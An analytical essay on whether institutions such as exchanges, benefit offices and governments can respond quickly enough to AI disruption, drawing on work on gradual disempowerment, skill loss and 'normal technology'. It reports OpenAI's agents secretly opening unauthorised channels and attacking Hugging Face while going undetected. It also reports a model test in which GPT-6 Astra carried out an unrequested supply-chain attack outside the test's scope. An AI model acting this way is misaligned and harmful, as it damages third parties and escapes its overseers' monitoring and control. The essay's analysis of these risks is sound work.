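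In 2010, the futures exchange had a tool for pausing trading. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that it stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds at 2:45 and 28 seconds. CME Group, which owns the exchange, says the price then rose by more than 40 points in three minutes. The stock market had no such tool and kept falling. CME has an interest in crediting its own system, and one episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the contrast is striking. Five seconds is too short for people to work out much, so the pause probably helped mainly by giving buyers, including automated ones, time to arrive.

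American stock exchanges had a market-wide circuit breaker in 2010, but that year's flash crash was not large enough to trigger it. Within months, the SEC approved a trial that paused trading in any large company's shares if their price moved by 10% in five minutes. Exchanges later replaced this with price bands, which block trades outside a set range and pause trading only if the price stays at the edge. The market-wide rule now stops all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% during the day, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% threshold stopped trading four times in March 2020.

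Trading halts can cause harm. An investor who urgently needs cash cannot sell, and a bank may be unable to reduce a risk it has taken elsewhere. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closed it for the day if it fell 7%. Because the thresholds were so close together, investors hurried to sell as soon as trading resumed after the first halt. The breaker closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and the regulator then abandoned it.

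Halts also work badly if each firm has its own. Berman says that in the flash crash of May 2010, many firms stopped trading at different times and in different ways, which made the shortage of buyers worse. An exchange can avoid this because it runs the system everyone trades through and can stop them all at once. Stopping for a few minutes usually does little harm, and an exchange can also cancel some bad trades afterwards, as American exchanges did in 2010.

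Governments have a harder time stopping automated decisions. If a benefit office shuts off its software, claimants do not get paid. The office would need a safer fallback, such as continuing existing payments and holding refusals until a caseworker has read them. That would pay some people who are not entitled to the money, and the government would have to accept the expense in advance.

Somebody must also be willing to stop the system. From 2016, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme automatically sent welfare recipients demands for repayment. It assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year, though many worked irregularly. Newspapers were reporting many complaints by January 2017, yet the government used the method until November 2019, and in 2020 it agreed to refund A$721 million. Ministers could have ended the scheme at any time, but doing so meant giving up expected savings and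 admitting a mistake.

A halt is harder still in war, because neither side can switch off the other's weapons, and an army that pauses alone gives its enemy time to attack. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the two governments had time to negotiate by letter, but letters would be too slow to stop weapons that respond to each other in seconds. Rival governments could agree on a halt beforehand, but each would have to trust that the other's weapons would stop, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

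### How long it takes to notice

An exchange can trigger a trading halt using a single number, the price. Most institutions have no such number, and it may take them a long time to notice what their AI systems are doing. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is one of the few cases with known dates. The agents attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably been responsible.

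OpenAI took much longer to notice the agents' activity before the attack. OpenAI says the agents opened unauthorised channels in May, but it did not detect this until mid-July, after Hugging Face's disclosure (Torreggiani and colleagues).

These agents were not behaving as intended, so the incident is useful here only as evidence of how long one of the most capable AI companies took to notice what its own agents were doing. Aligned systems might be easier to monitor, since they would report honestly on their actions. But their mistakes might also be harder to notice, because there may be no unauthorised channel for security staff to look for. If a bank's AI becomes slightly too cautious about lending to small firms, every decision is authorised, and the problem shows only if somebody thinks to calculate the totals.

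### Gradual disempowerment

In the trading accidents, people knew within minutes that they wanted the machines to stop. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower loss of control in which people might never reach that point. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, even if each AI system follows its instructions.

Their argument begins with why these systems serve people. The paper calls an economy or a state "aligned" when it broadly gives people what they want, a wider use of the word than for a single AI system. People influence these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending about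 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content, and soldiers and officials can also refuse orders.

If AI does most of this work, the dependence weakens. In the invented country, revenue from wage taxes would fall first. Once most of the government's money came from taxes on the profits of automated firms, it would have less financial reason to care whether citizens were skilled and healthy. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, which can often ignore their citizens because they hardly tax them. Deliberate control also weakens, because a strike doesn't threaten a firm that needs no workers, and people without wages have little to spend.

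Finally, the losses reinforce each other. Firms that profit from automation can spend money on lobbying and advertising against limits on it. A government could tax those firms and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state depended less on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if this continued far enough, people could permanently lose the ability to direct resources to their own needs, which might even lead to human extinction.

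This matters for response time because people would become less able to respond the longer they waited. A benefit office that hires caseworkers two years late still helps the people in the queue, but citizens who decide after twenty years that they want their influence back might find that strikes, taxes and spending no longer give them much bargaining power.

The most obvious objection is that people have adapted to new machines before. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do more complex work, whereas AI might do the complex work too. Their reply assumes that AI will be better and cheaper at nearly all of that work. If people remain necessary for a substantial part of it, the dependence on them will weaken but not disappear.

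The paper argues that people might not be alarmed enough to stop what was happening, because the economy could be growing quickly and public services improving at the same time. It also argues that a healthy state would be unlikely to correct an unhealthy economy, because the economy also influences the state. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both law and public opinion. But governments in many countries did eventually restrict smoking heavily despite the industry's opposition, so the example is better evidence that such corrections are slow than that they fail.

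The comparison with oil states is weak. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions, and political scientists dispute how far oil causes authoritarian rule elsewhere. Pensioners also fit the theory poorly. Most do no paid work and receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and that the soldiers and officials who respect elections are also human. No state has ever been able to do without nearly all of its citizens' work, so nobody knows whether votes alone would keep governments responsive to citizens.

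The paper makes a good case that economic dependence protects people and that AI could weaken it. Its conclusion that the loss would be permanent and general is much less certain, because every other protection would also have to fail.

### A model of skills lost through delegation

Citizens and officials who want to take decisions back also need to know how to make them. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how that knowledge might disappear. H is people's ability at a task, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the task they delegate to AI. Ability changes at the rate

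H′ = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part represents learning. People learn only from the share of work they still do, 1 − D, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets them learn again even if they have no skill left. The second part represents forgetting, which grows with delegation. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

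Delegation changes at the rate

D′ = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

Here K is the AI's ability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others are delegating. The constants γ and δ set the strength of these two effects.

If K is below 1, this system has two stable states. People either do everything themselves and keep their full ability, or delegate everything and have none left. Small changes die out in both states, but a large enough change can move a society from one to the other. The skilled state itself becomes unstable only when K reaches 1.

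The paper's threshold of about 0.85 comes from simulations of 100 people whose behaviour is partly random, which pushes some of them into dependence earlier. Average ability stays above 0.80 while K is below 0.80, but it falls to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. A small improvement in the AI can therefore cause a large loss of skill. With other settings, the threshold ranges from 0.82 to 0.92.

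The evidence for forgetting is better than the evidence for a threshold. In one study that Park and colleagues use, 19 experienced doctors did colonoscopies with AI help for 12 weeks. When they then worked without it, they found growths at a rate 21% lower than before. The paper also uses the Turkish maths experiment and a study in which 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of awareness in a simulator. It treats that failure rate as a 38% loss of ability, which is doubtful, because a pilot can narrowly fail a test without having lost more than a third of her skill.

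Park and colleagues concede that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the two stable states or the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. Their model closely fits school maths scores from 15 countries, but it uses internet access as a stand-in for delegation, and they accept that this cannot show what caused scores to fall. They also divide GPT-4's scores on four tests by those of human experts, and estimate that it was near the threshold in March 2023. This estimate is probably too high because it relies on test scores, and they call such figures upper bounds.

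The claim that lost skills are practically impossible to recover is also too strong. The paper says that recovery is "orders of magnitude slower" than the loss, but this is true only at the very start, because learning speeds up as skill returns. If people stopped using AI altogether, they would go from no ability to half of the maximum in about 4.6/α units of time, according to the first equation. Under complete delegation, ability halves in about 0.69/β units. With the rates fitted to the school scores (α = 0.013 and β = 0.004), the loss takes about 170 units and the recovery about 350. In this model, people fail to regain their skills mainly because they keep delegating to an AI that remains better than they are.

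Regular practice would slow the loss. In the simulations with K at 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raises their final ability from 0.16 to 0.31. The paper describes this as preserving 92% more ability, and in one place as preserving most of it, but 0.31 is less than a third of the maximum. Ability stays above half only if people do 40% of tasks themselves. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) recommends something similar for governments. Sahoo expects institutions to treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. The paper would therefore reserve some important decisions for people, even if they decide more slowly, so that they keep the ability to make them.

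The invented benefit office has enough caseworkers to do this. If they decided 40% of the 550,000 monthly claims without help, they would handle 220,000, well below the 350,000 they can manage. They could spend the rest of their time checking samples of the AI's decisions, and no queue would form. But the government would have to keep paying all its caseworkers while its wage tax revenue fell, and dismissing most of them would be an easy way to save money.

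## Will slow adoption of AI give institutions enough time?

Institutions could handle most of these problems more easily if AI spread slowly. In the invented country, no queue forms if firms take five years or more to replace the three million employees. The best-known case for expecting slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy and society, but over decades.

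Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep improving rapidly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they find it strange that many readers came to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing. By the same reasoning, a record-breaking new model would not count against their view.

### From the laboratory to the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to its effects on society into four stages, the last of which they call diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan calls this stage adaptation, which avoids confusion with diffusion in the wider sense.

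| Stage | Example | How people measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Test scores | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps | A product has to be reliable as well as capable |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and risky uses need safety checks |
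| Adaptation | Products tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

A capable model can be far from a useful product. Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, a summary reviewed by the essay's authors, quotes the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

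Slow adoption can also hold back invention. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers needed data from real roads before they could make each improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of AI's future progress to resemble that of self-driving cars.

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, which discusses a paper by the economic historian Paul David, notes that the light bulb dates from 1879. Around 1900, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery.

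In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor changed little else. The big gains came when engineers gave every machine its own small motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This often required a new building, and an owner with a sound old factory had little reason to pull it down. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, puts the delay at nearly half a century and adds that factories also needed new skills and business models. The IMF (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's economic gains had also been slow to arrive, coming only after 1830.

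Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it. This would give employers, courts, insurers and regulators many chances to intervene. In medicine, one of their examples, most American doctors say they use AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. The share who ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. Doctors also have to consider malpractice suits and professional codes before they rely on AI for more.

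The conclusion about risk is too broad, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any customer had adopted the model.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

Narayanan and Kapoor used to think that AI seemed to be spreading unusually fast mainly because of a cognitive bias, but in the guide they admit they were wrong. People got used to the internet gradually, as computers became cheaper and more websites appeared. But a new AI feature can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release, and all of them have to decide at once whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor still think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people and organisations take as long as ever to change how they work.

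They have also become more explicit about what could prove them wrong. In a footnote to the guide, they accept that their whole thesis might be mistaken, and that this is more likely if AI achieves *recursive self-improvement*, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" something like this happens.

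Narayanan also said that institutions would have to respond faster to AI than they did to social media. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he pointed out that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to catch up with the effects of social media.

### Evidence that adoption is slow

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in early 2031. If it follows an S-shaped curve through the same two data points, it will reach 50% in late 2029. Two data points are too few for a reliable forecast, but even the slower path would take less than five years from July 2026. The EU will have taken more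 than six and a half years to apply its duties for high-risk AI.

The Census figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size. Large firms use AI far more than small ones, so the figure understates the share of people whose employer uses it. But it also counts a firm that has barely started using AI the same as one that has reorganised around it. Workers, too, differ in how much they rely on AI. Gallup found that half of American workers had used it at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it daily.

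AI has had little effect on profits so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This doesn't necessarily mean that change is slow. Competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers, so a firm could replace its claims staff without becoming more profitable.

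Software is a better test because programmers have adopted AI fastest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, offer an explanation. They divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result, and argue that AI mainly speeds up the execution. In the interview with Mounk, Narayanan put each part at roughly a third of the work. If AI makes execution 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%), a project takes

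2/3 + (1/3)/2.8 ≈ 0.79

of the time it used to, so engineers can finish about 27% more projects. This is remarkably close to the measured 30%. The match may be partly luck, because the thirds are rough and more coding activity is not quite the same as faster work. Still, the calculation shows how a very large improvement in one part of a job can have a modest effect on the whole. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, output would rise by only 50%.

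### Evidence that adoption is fast

A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Netflix or Spotify. Narayanan and Kapoor call the chart misleading because Netflix required a subscription and Spotify was at first invitation-only. They add that ChatGPT took roughly another year to reach 200 million users, once the curious early users had tried it.

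They leave out the later growth. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 800 million that October, which was the second doubling in little more than a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor also report that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, less than 1% of its users used them on any given day. That figure came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and covered only people with free accounts. Among Plus subscribers it was 7%. Within days of the launch of GPT-5, which switches to longer thinking automatically, the shares rose to 7% of free users and 24% of Plus subscribers. OpenAI had removed a barrier to adoption with one update, without users having to learn anything, but it could not remove a hospital's approval procedure that way.

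AI companies' revenue has also grown quickly. Sherwood News put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, and The Business Times put it at more than $40 billion in August 2026, which means it doubled about every seven months. Anthropic's passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source cited by Reuters. Customers rarely keep paying for software they don't use, so revenue is better evidence of use than a count of people who have tried a chatbot.

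But the share of American firms using AI rose by only about a fifth in eight months, so much of the revenue growth probably came from existing customers using AI more heavily. The two companies' combined revenue is still equal to only about a third of 1% of American GDP, and part of it comes from abroad. Adoption seems to be deep and fast in a few places, such as software firms, and shallow or slow in most others. This is compatible with Vinsel's (2026) view in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people are taking up generative AI in an entirely ordinary way. However, average adoption across the economy is a poor guide to the harms that a few heavy users could cause.

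### Does the harm require wide adoption?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that slow adoption does not protect against everything. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asks whether AI is normal at all, had agreed with them about jobs but not about safety. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. The essay explains that their forecast about jobs depends on how quickly AI spreads, but that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI.

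The same test can be applied to other harms, including some that result from misuse.

| Harm | Who has to adopt AI first? | Does slow adoption give institutions time? |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Employers in many industries | Yes, unless the layoffs come in bursts |
| Cyberattack | One capable attacker | No, and slow defenders make it worse |
| Persuasion | A few campaigns with access to an audience | A little |
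| Research acceleration | A few AI companies | No |

**Job loss** depends most on wide adoption, but even when adoption is slow on average, many layoffs can come in a single year. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that most of the recent decline in routine American jobs happened in and around recessions. Suppose the invented country's three million layoffs take place over twenty years, but half come in one recession year. The offices then receive 125,000 extra applications a month, and the queue reaches 900,000 by the end of that year. Firms can also stop hiring beginners long before they reorganise anything.

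The threat from AI-assisted cyberattacks depends on what the best model available to an attacker can do. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it reported results above that trend.

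The institute later tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the scope of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs. A simulation may be easier than a defended network, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. But Narayanan and Kapoor themselves estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

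Slow adoption also leaves defenders exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems at real risk. They are fairly optimistic about defence because programs have been better than people at finding certain software flaws for years, and although these programs were free to everyone, defenders gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems. But they also recall in the same essay that attackers and defenders were completely out of balance for a time when the first internet worms spread, and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

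They prefer to build resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from attacks. This requires legislators, agencies and many local bodies to act, and they concede that the American government is bad at coordinating such work. So by their own account, attackers could catch up within months while the government takes much longer to respond. For cyberattacks, their argument is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't suggest that institutions will have enough time.

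**Persuasion** is harder to classify. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes the prediction look doubtful but doesn't refute it, since giving money away is not necessarily against the giver's interests.

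A single campaign could use a persuasive AI system on people who have never adopted AI themselves. The campaign would still need their attention, which participants in an experiment have already agreed to give. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the widely predicted AI manipulation of elections had not happened. Access to an audience may therefore limit persuasion more than the model's ability does. That limit weakens as more people talk to chatbots every day.

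**Research acceleration** requires adoption at only a few AI companies, which are among the keenest users of AI. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the level is uncertain. But even a much smaller rise would be far faster than the Census's figure for ordinary firms, a rise of four percentage points in eight months.

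There is also evidence that AI cannot yet do AI research alone. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor list the findings in *At a glance* under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Faster research would not replace an insurance clerk overnight, because the insurer would still have to adopt the product. But it would bring forward harms that need almost no adoption, and it could lead to the self-improvement that Narayanan and Kapoor name as their exception.

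### Could AI agents remove the bottlenecks?

Newman suggests that AI could be adopted faster than past technologies, partly because AI agents might adapt themselves to firms. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors, whereas an AI agent might read a firm's manuals, operate its old software and ask colleagues when something is unclear. He adds that start-ups could also outcompete firms that are slow to change, as Uber did with taxi companies.

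In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI could not learn any task a person does, including managing other AIs. Developers could pay people to record themselves at work and then train models on the recordings.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better capabilities alone will not be enough to automate deciding and delivering, partly because customers want somebody to be accountable for the result. In the interview with Mounk, Narayanan also pointed out that AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing.

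This is good evidence about the effects of today's AI, which mostly handles execution, but not about what will happen once AI can also decide and deliver. Accountability may also be a weaker barrier than it seems, because a person or company can be held responsible for an AI's decisions without anyone checking each one. Waymo, for example, is responsible for its self-driving taxis even though nobody sits at the wheel. If AI did all the execution and half of the deciding and delivering, the earlier figures imply that the same engineers could produce three times as much as before, and an employer might well need fewer of them.

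Current agents still need a lot of supervision. Help Net Security reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. New firms can also take a long time to win customers, even though they have no old habits to change. Online shops had no old stores to convert, but thirty years after Amazon was founded they had only about a sixth of American retail sales. A firm that sells legal or accounting work online could probably grow faster, since it needs no warehouses.

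Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that adoption will take decades is therefore fairly convincing for AI like today's, but much less so for AGI, which could also make most of the decisions and deliver most of the work. Regulation and custom would still slow adoption in hospitals and courts, but an office that sells its work online might change within a few years.

### When government is the slowest adopter

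Many public bodies change more slowly than the firms around them. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious. The rules and procedures that protect people from hasty uses of AI also slow the public bodies that have to deal with its effects.

Suppose a country's benefit offices refuse 60,000 applications a month, and 6,000 people appeal. Someone then releases a free AI service that writes a competent appeal in a few minutes, and appeals rise to 30,000 a month. The officials who read appeals by hand now have five times as much work, even though no employer has replaced a worker with AI. Claimants can start using the service in an evening, but the office may need years to buy software, test it and change its procedures.

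Narayanan says governments must balance hasty adoption against runaway bureaucracy. He recommends that they encourage the spread of AI and invest in what makes it useful, such as training and digital records. This would eventually help the appeals office, but training staff and digitising files also take time. The office could buy a system immediately without testing it, but Australia's Robodebt scheme showed that a government can keep using a bad system for years.

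## Can AI itself help institutions respond faster?

An office that receives five times as many appeals because claimants use AI could also use AI to answer them. Legislators could use it to draft bills, and ministers could use it to compare remedies. If later systems will do these tasks much better than people can, preparing for disruption now might be a waste of effort.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe and then reply to the argument that alignment work is the only useful preparation for *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human. According to this argument, a misaligned superintelligence would take over, so plans for benefit offices would not matter. If it were aligned, people could ask it to solve their other problems.

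The argument holds for some tasks. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, searching by hand for new drugs today makes little sense if AI will soon search far faster. The government of the invented country would also gain little by spending a year designing a course that AI could design in a day. But it would still have to hire teachers and find classrooms.

### When waiting fails

Some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's most serious example is a political leader or company head who uses moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. A superintelligence built later could not restore the balance of power, because it would belong to the people who had seized control.

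AI that can replace three million office workers can presumably process benefit claims as well, but it can still reach the benefit office too late to help, even if the technology exists on the first day. The insurers need only their managers' approval to install it, while the benefit office has to get through public procurement and security checks. The argument that disruption can arrive before help is one of the strongest replies to the claim that AI will help institutions keep up, because it does not depend on any guess about superintelligence.

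The time it takes to train people and reach agreements is a similarly strong reason to start early. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would speed this up dramatically. A minister who has to judge an AI's advice also needs some background knowledge, which takes time to acquire even with an excellent tutor. Terms of office usually last years, so the people in power when a crisis begins will probably have to handle it.

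The case for acting early to set precedents is weaker. Governments are now settling norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last important one, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. But an early rule can also preserve a mistake, and governments can reinterpret a text without changing it. The treaty forbids countries from claiming territory in space, yet in 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its companies own what they mine there.

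Finally, some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, one with an 80% chance of winning and the other with a 20% chance, and the winner will control all the world's resources. Suppose each country values a share of the resources at the square root of its size, so the first half is worth more to it than the second.

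| | Value of racing | Value of a guaranteed 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|
| Country with an 80% chance | 0.80 | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 |
| Country with a 20% chance | 0.20 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 |

Both countries gain by agreeing to the split in advance. Once the first country knows it has won, keeping the agreement means giving up a fifth of everything for nothing in return. Its incentive to agree shrinks even before then, because if it becomes 99% sure of winning, a guaranteed 99% share is worth only about 0.005 more to it than racing.

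The logic is sound, but the winner of the race could still break a promise made before it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such a promise is very hard to make credible, and suggest that AI could help. But that help might not exist until one country is already confident of winning. The same idea seems more practical within a country, where nearly everyone might support a law against a small group seizing the government, and courts and officials already exist to enforce it.

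### Which lags can AI shorten?

AI could help soonest with **recognition**, because computers can monitor payrolls, claims and incident reports continuously. There is also fairly good evidence that AI can forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which people and models estimate the probabilities of future events. The institute scores them by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, adjusted for difficulty. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101. If the trend continued, models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

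Somebody has already chosen the test's questions, whereas a ministry has to realise that it should ask about claims from insurance clerks and then believe the answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials could already get better advice from impartial experts but often choose advisers for their loyalty or ideology. Officials might likewise choose an AI that agrees with them.

Decisions are harder to speed up because drafting is a small part of them. In 2023 a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT for a law about stolen water meters and had a draft within seconds. The council passed it unanimously, and he revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. But the European Commission had a complete text of the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiations took more than three years after that, so instant drafting would have saved hardly any time.

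AI might shorten some negotiations. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI delegates that exchange secrets from the parties they represent, find a deal, and erase everything except its terms. This could help two governments that would agree if they dared to reveal what they would accept. It would help much less in the dispute over whether a federal AI law should override state laws, because each side already knows what the other wants and opposes it.

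AI can also help officials read what the public sends them. In 2025 the British government tried its tool Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The government, which was judging its own product, reported that Consult identified nearly the same themes as officials did.

**Implementation** contains the most routine work. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI on such work with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. Participants chose either a document task, answering questions about insurers' financial reports, or a data task, analysing a large insurance dataset. They did a first exercise without AI, then worked either with or without a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

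| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents: average quality score | 1.89 | 2.21 |
| Documents: average time | 50 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Data: average score out of 40 | 36.5 | 32.3 |
| Data: average time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

AI improved the quality of work on documents by 17% and cut the time it took by 34%. People who had done poorly in the first exercise gained the most. On data tasks, AI made answers 12% worse and saved no significant time. With documents, AI did better when the answer was in one section than when staff had to gather it from the whole report.

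The trial was small, the staff timed themselves, and newer models would probably do better on data. But it compared randomly chosen groups, so its results are more reliable than most claims about AI in government. In a larger British trial, for example, 20,000 officials used Microsoft's Copilot for three months in late 2024 and reported saving 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at Britain's Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time staff saved had made them more productive.

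If AI cut the time per claim at the invented benefit offices by the same 34%, they could process about 530,000 claims a month instead of 350,000, and the queue after a year of layoffs would be about 240,000 people instead of 2.4 million. If the 34% saving applied only to reading documents, and that took half of a caseworker's time, they could process about 422,000 a month and the queue would reach 1.5 million. AI could therefore prevent a lot of harm without making any decisions, provided the offices had it working before the layoffs began.

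### Delays that give people a say

Some stages of a decision take time because they give the people affected a chance to respond. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. Even if an AI could correctly predict the outcome of almost every hearing, the state would still owe each recipient a hearing, because part of its purpose is to let her answer the case against her.

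Notice periods serve a similar purpose. The European Union gives national parliaments eight weeks to object that a proposed law covers something member states should decide for themselves. AI could summarise the proposal for each parliament in a minute, but the members would still need time to discuss it with each other and with the people they represent.

An election also needs enough time for opponents to organise and for voters to hear them. Even accurate AI predictions of what each citizen would say could not replace this process. They would not amount to consent, since people can't agree to a proposal they have never heard of, and citizens would have no chance to change their minds after listening to someone else.

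Appeals are partly different, because some of the wait is only a backlog. A claimant needs several weeks to find her documents and perhaps a lawyer, but she gains nothing from the months her file then spends waiting for review. One way to tell useful time from backlog is to ask whether the person affected can use it. AI can safely remove much of the backlog, but cutting the weeks she needs to prepare would speed up the institution by excluding her from the process.

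### Why governments adopt AI slowly

In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants working in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available models. Access has since become easier for some American officials. In August 2025, the federal government's purchasing agency announced government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But giving staff a chatbot is much simpler than building AI into the software that pays benefits.

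Eleven US federal agencies reported 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). For 159 of the 282, the agencies were still planning, buying or developing the system. Officials at 10 of 12 agencies said existing federal policy might not fit generative AI or could obstruct it. Three agencies reported delays while cloud products waited for security authorisation, and six had trouble finding or training experts.

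Buying an AI system can take longer than the emergency it is meant for. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases in depth. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told the auditors that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, including up to a year for approval. The sample does not represent the whole government, and these figures come from officials who wanted easier rules. Still, all five agencies the auditors interviewed said traditional purchasing was too slow for AI.

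At its recent pace, METR's time horizon would double six times in two years. A contract for one specific model would by then deliver a model far behind the best available. Agencies can avoid this by buying a service whose supplier updates the model, though each update needs testing again. Most of the contracts that GAO reviewed were for services.

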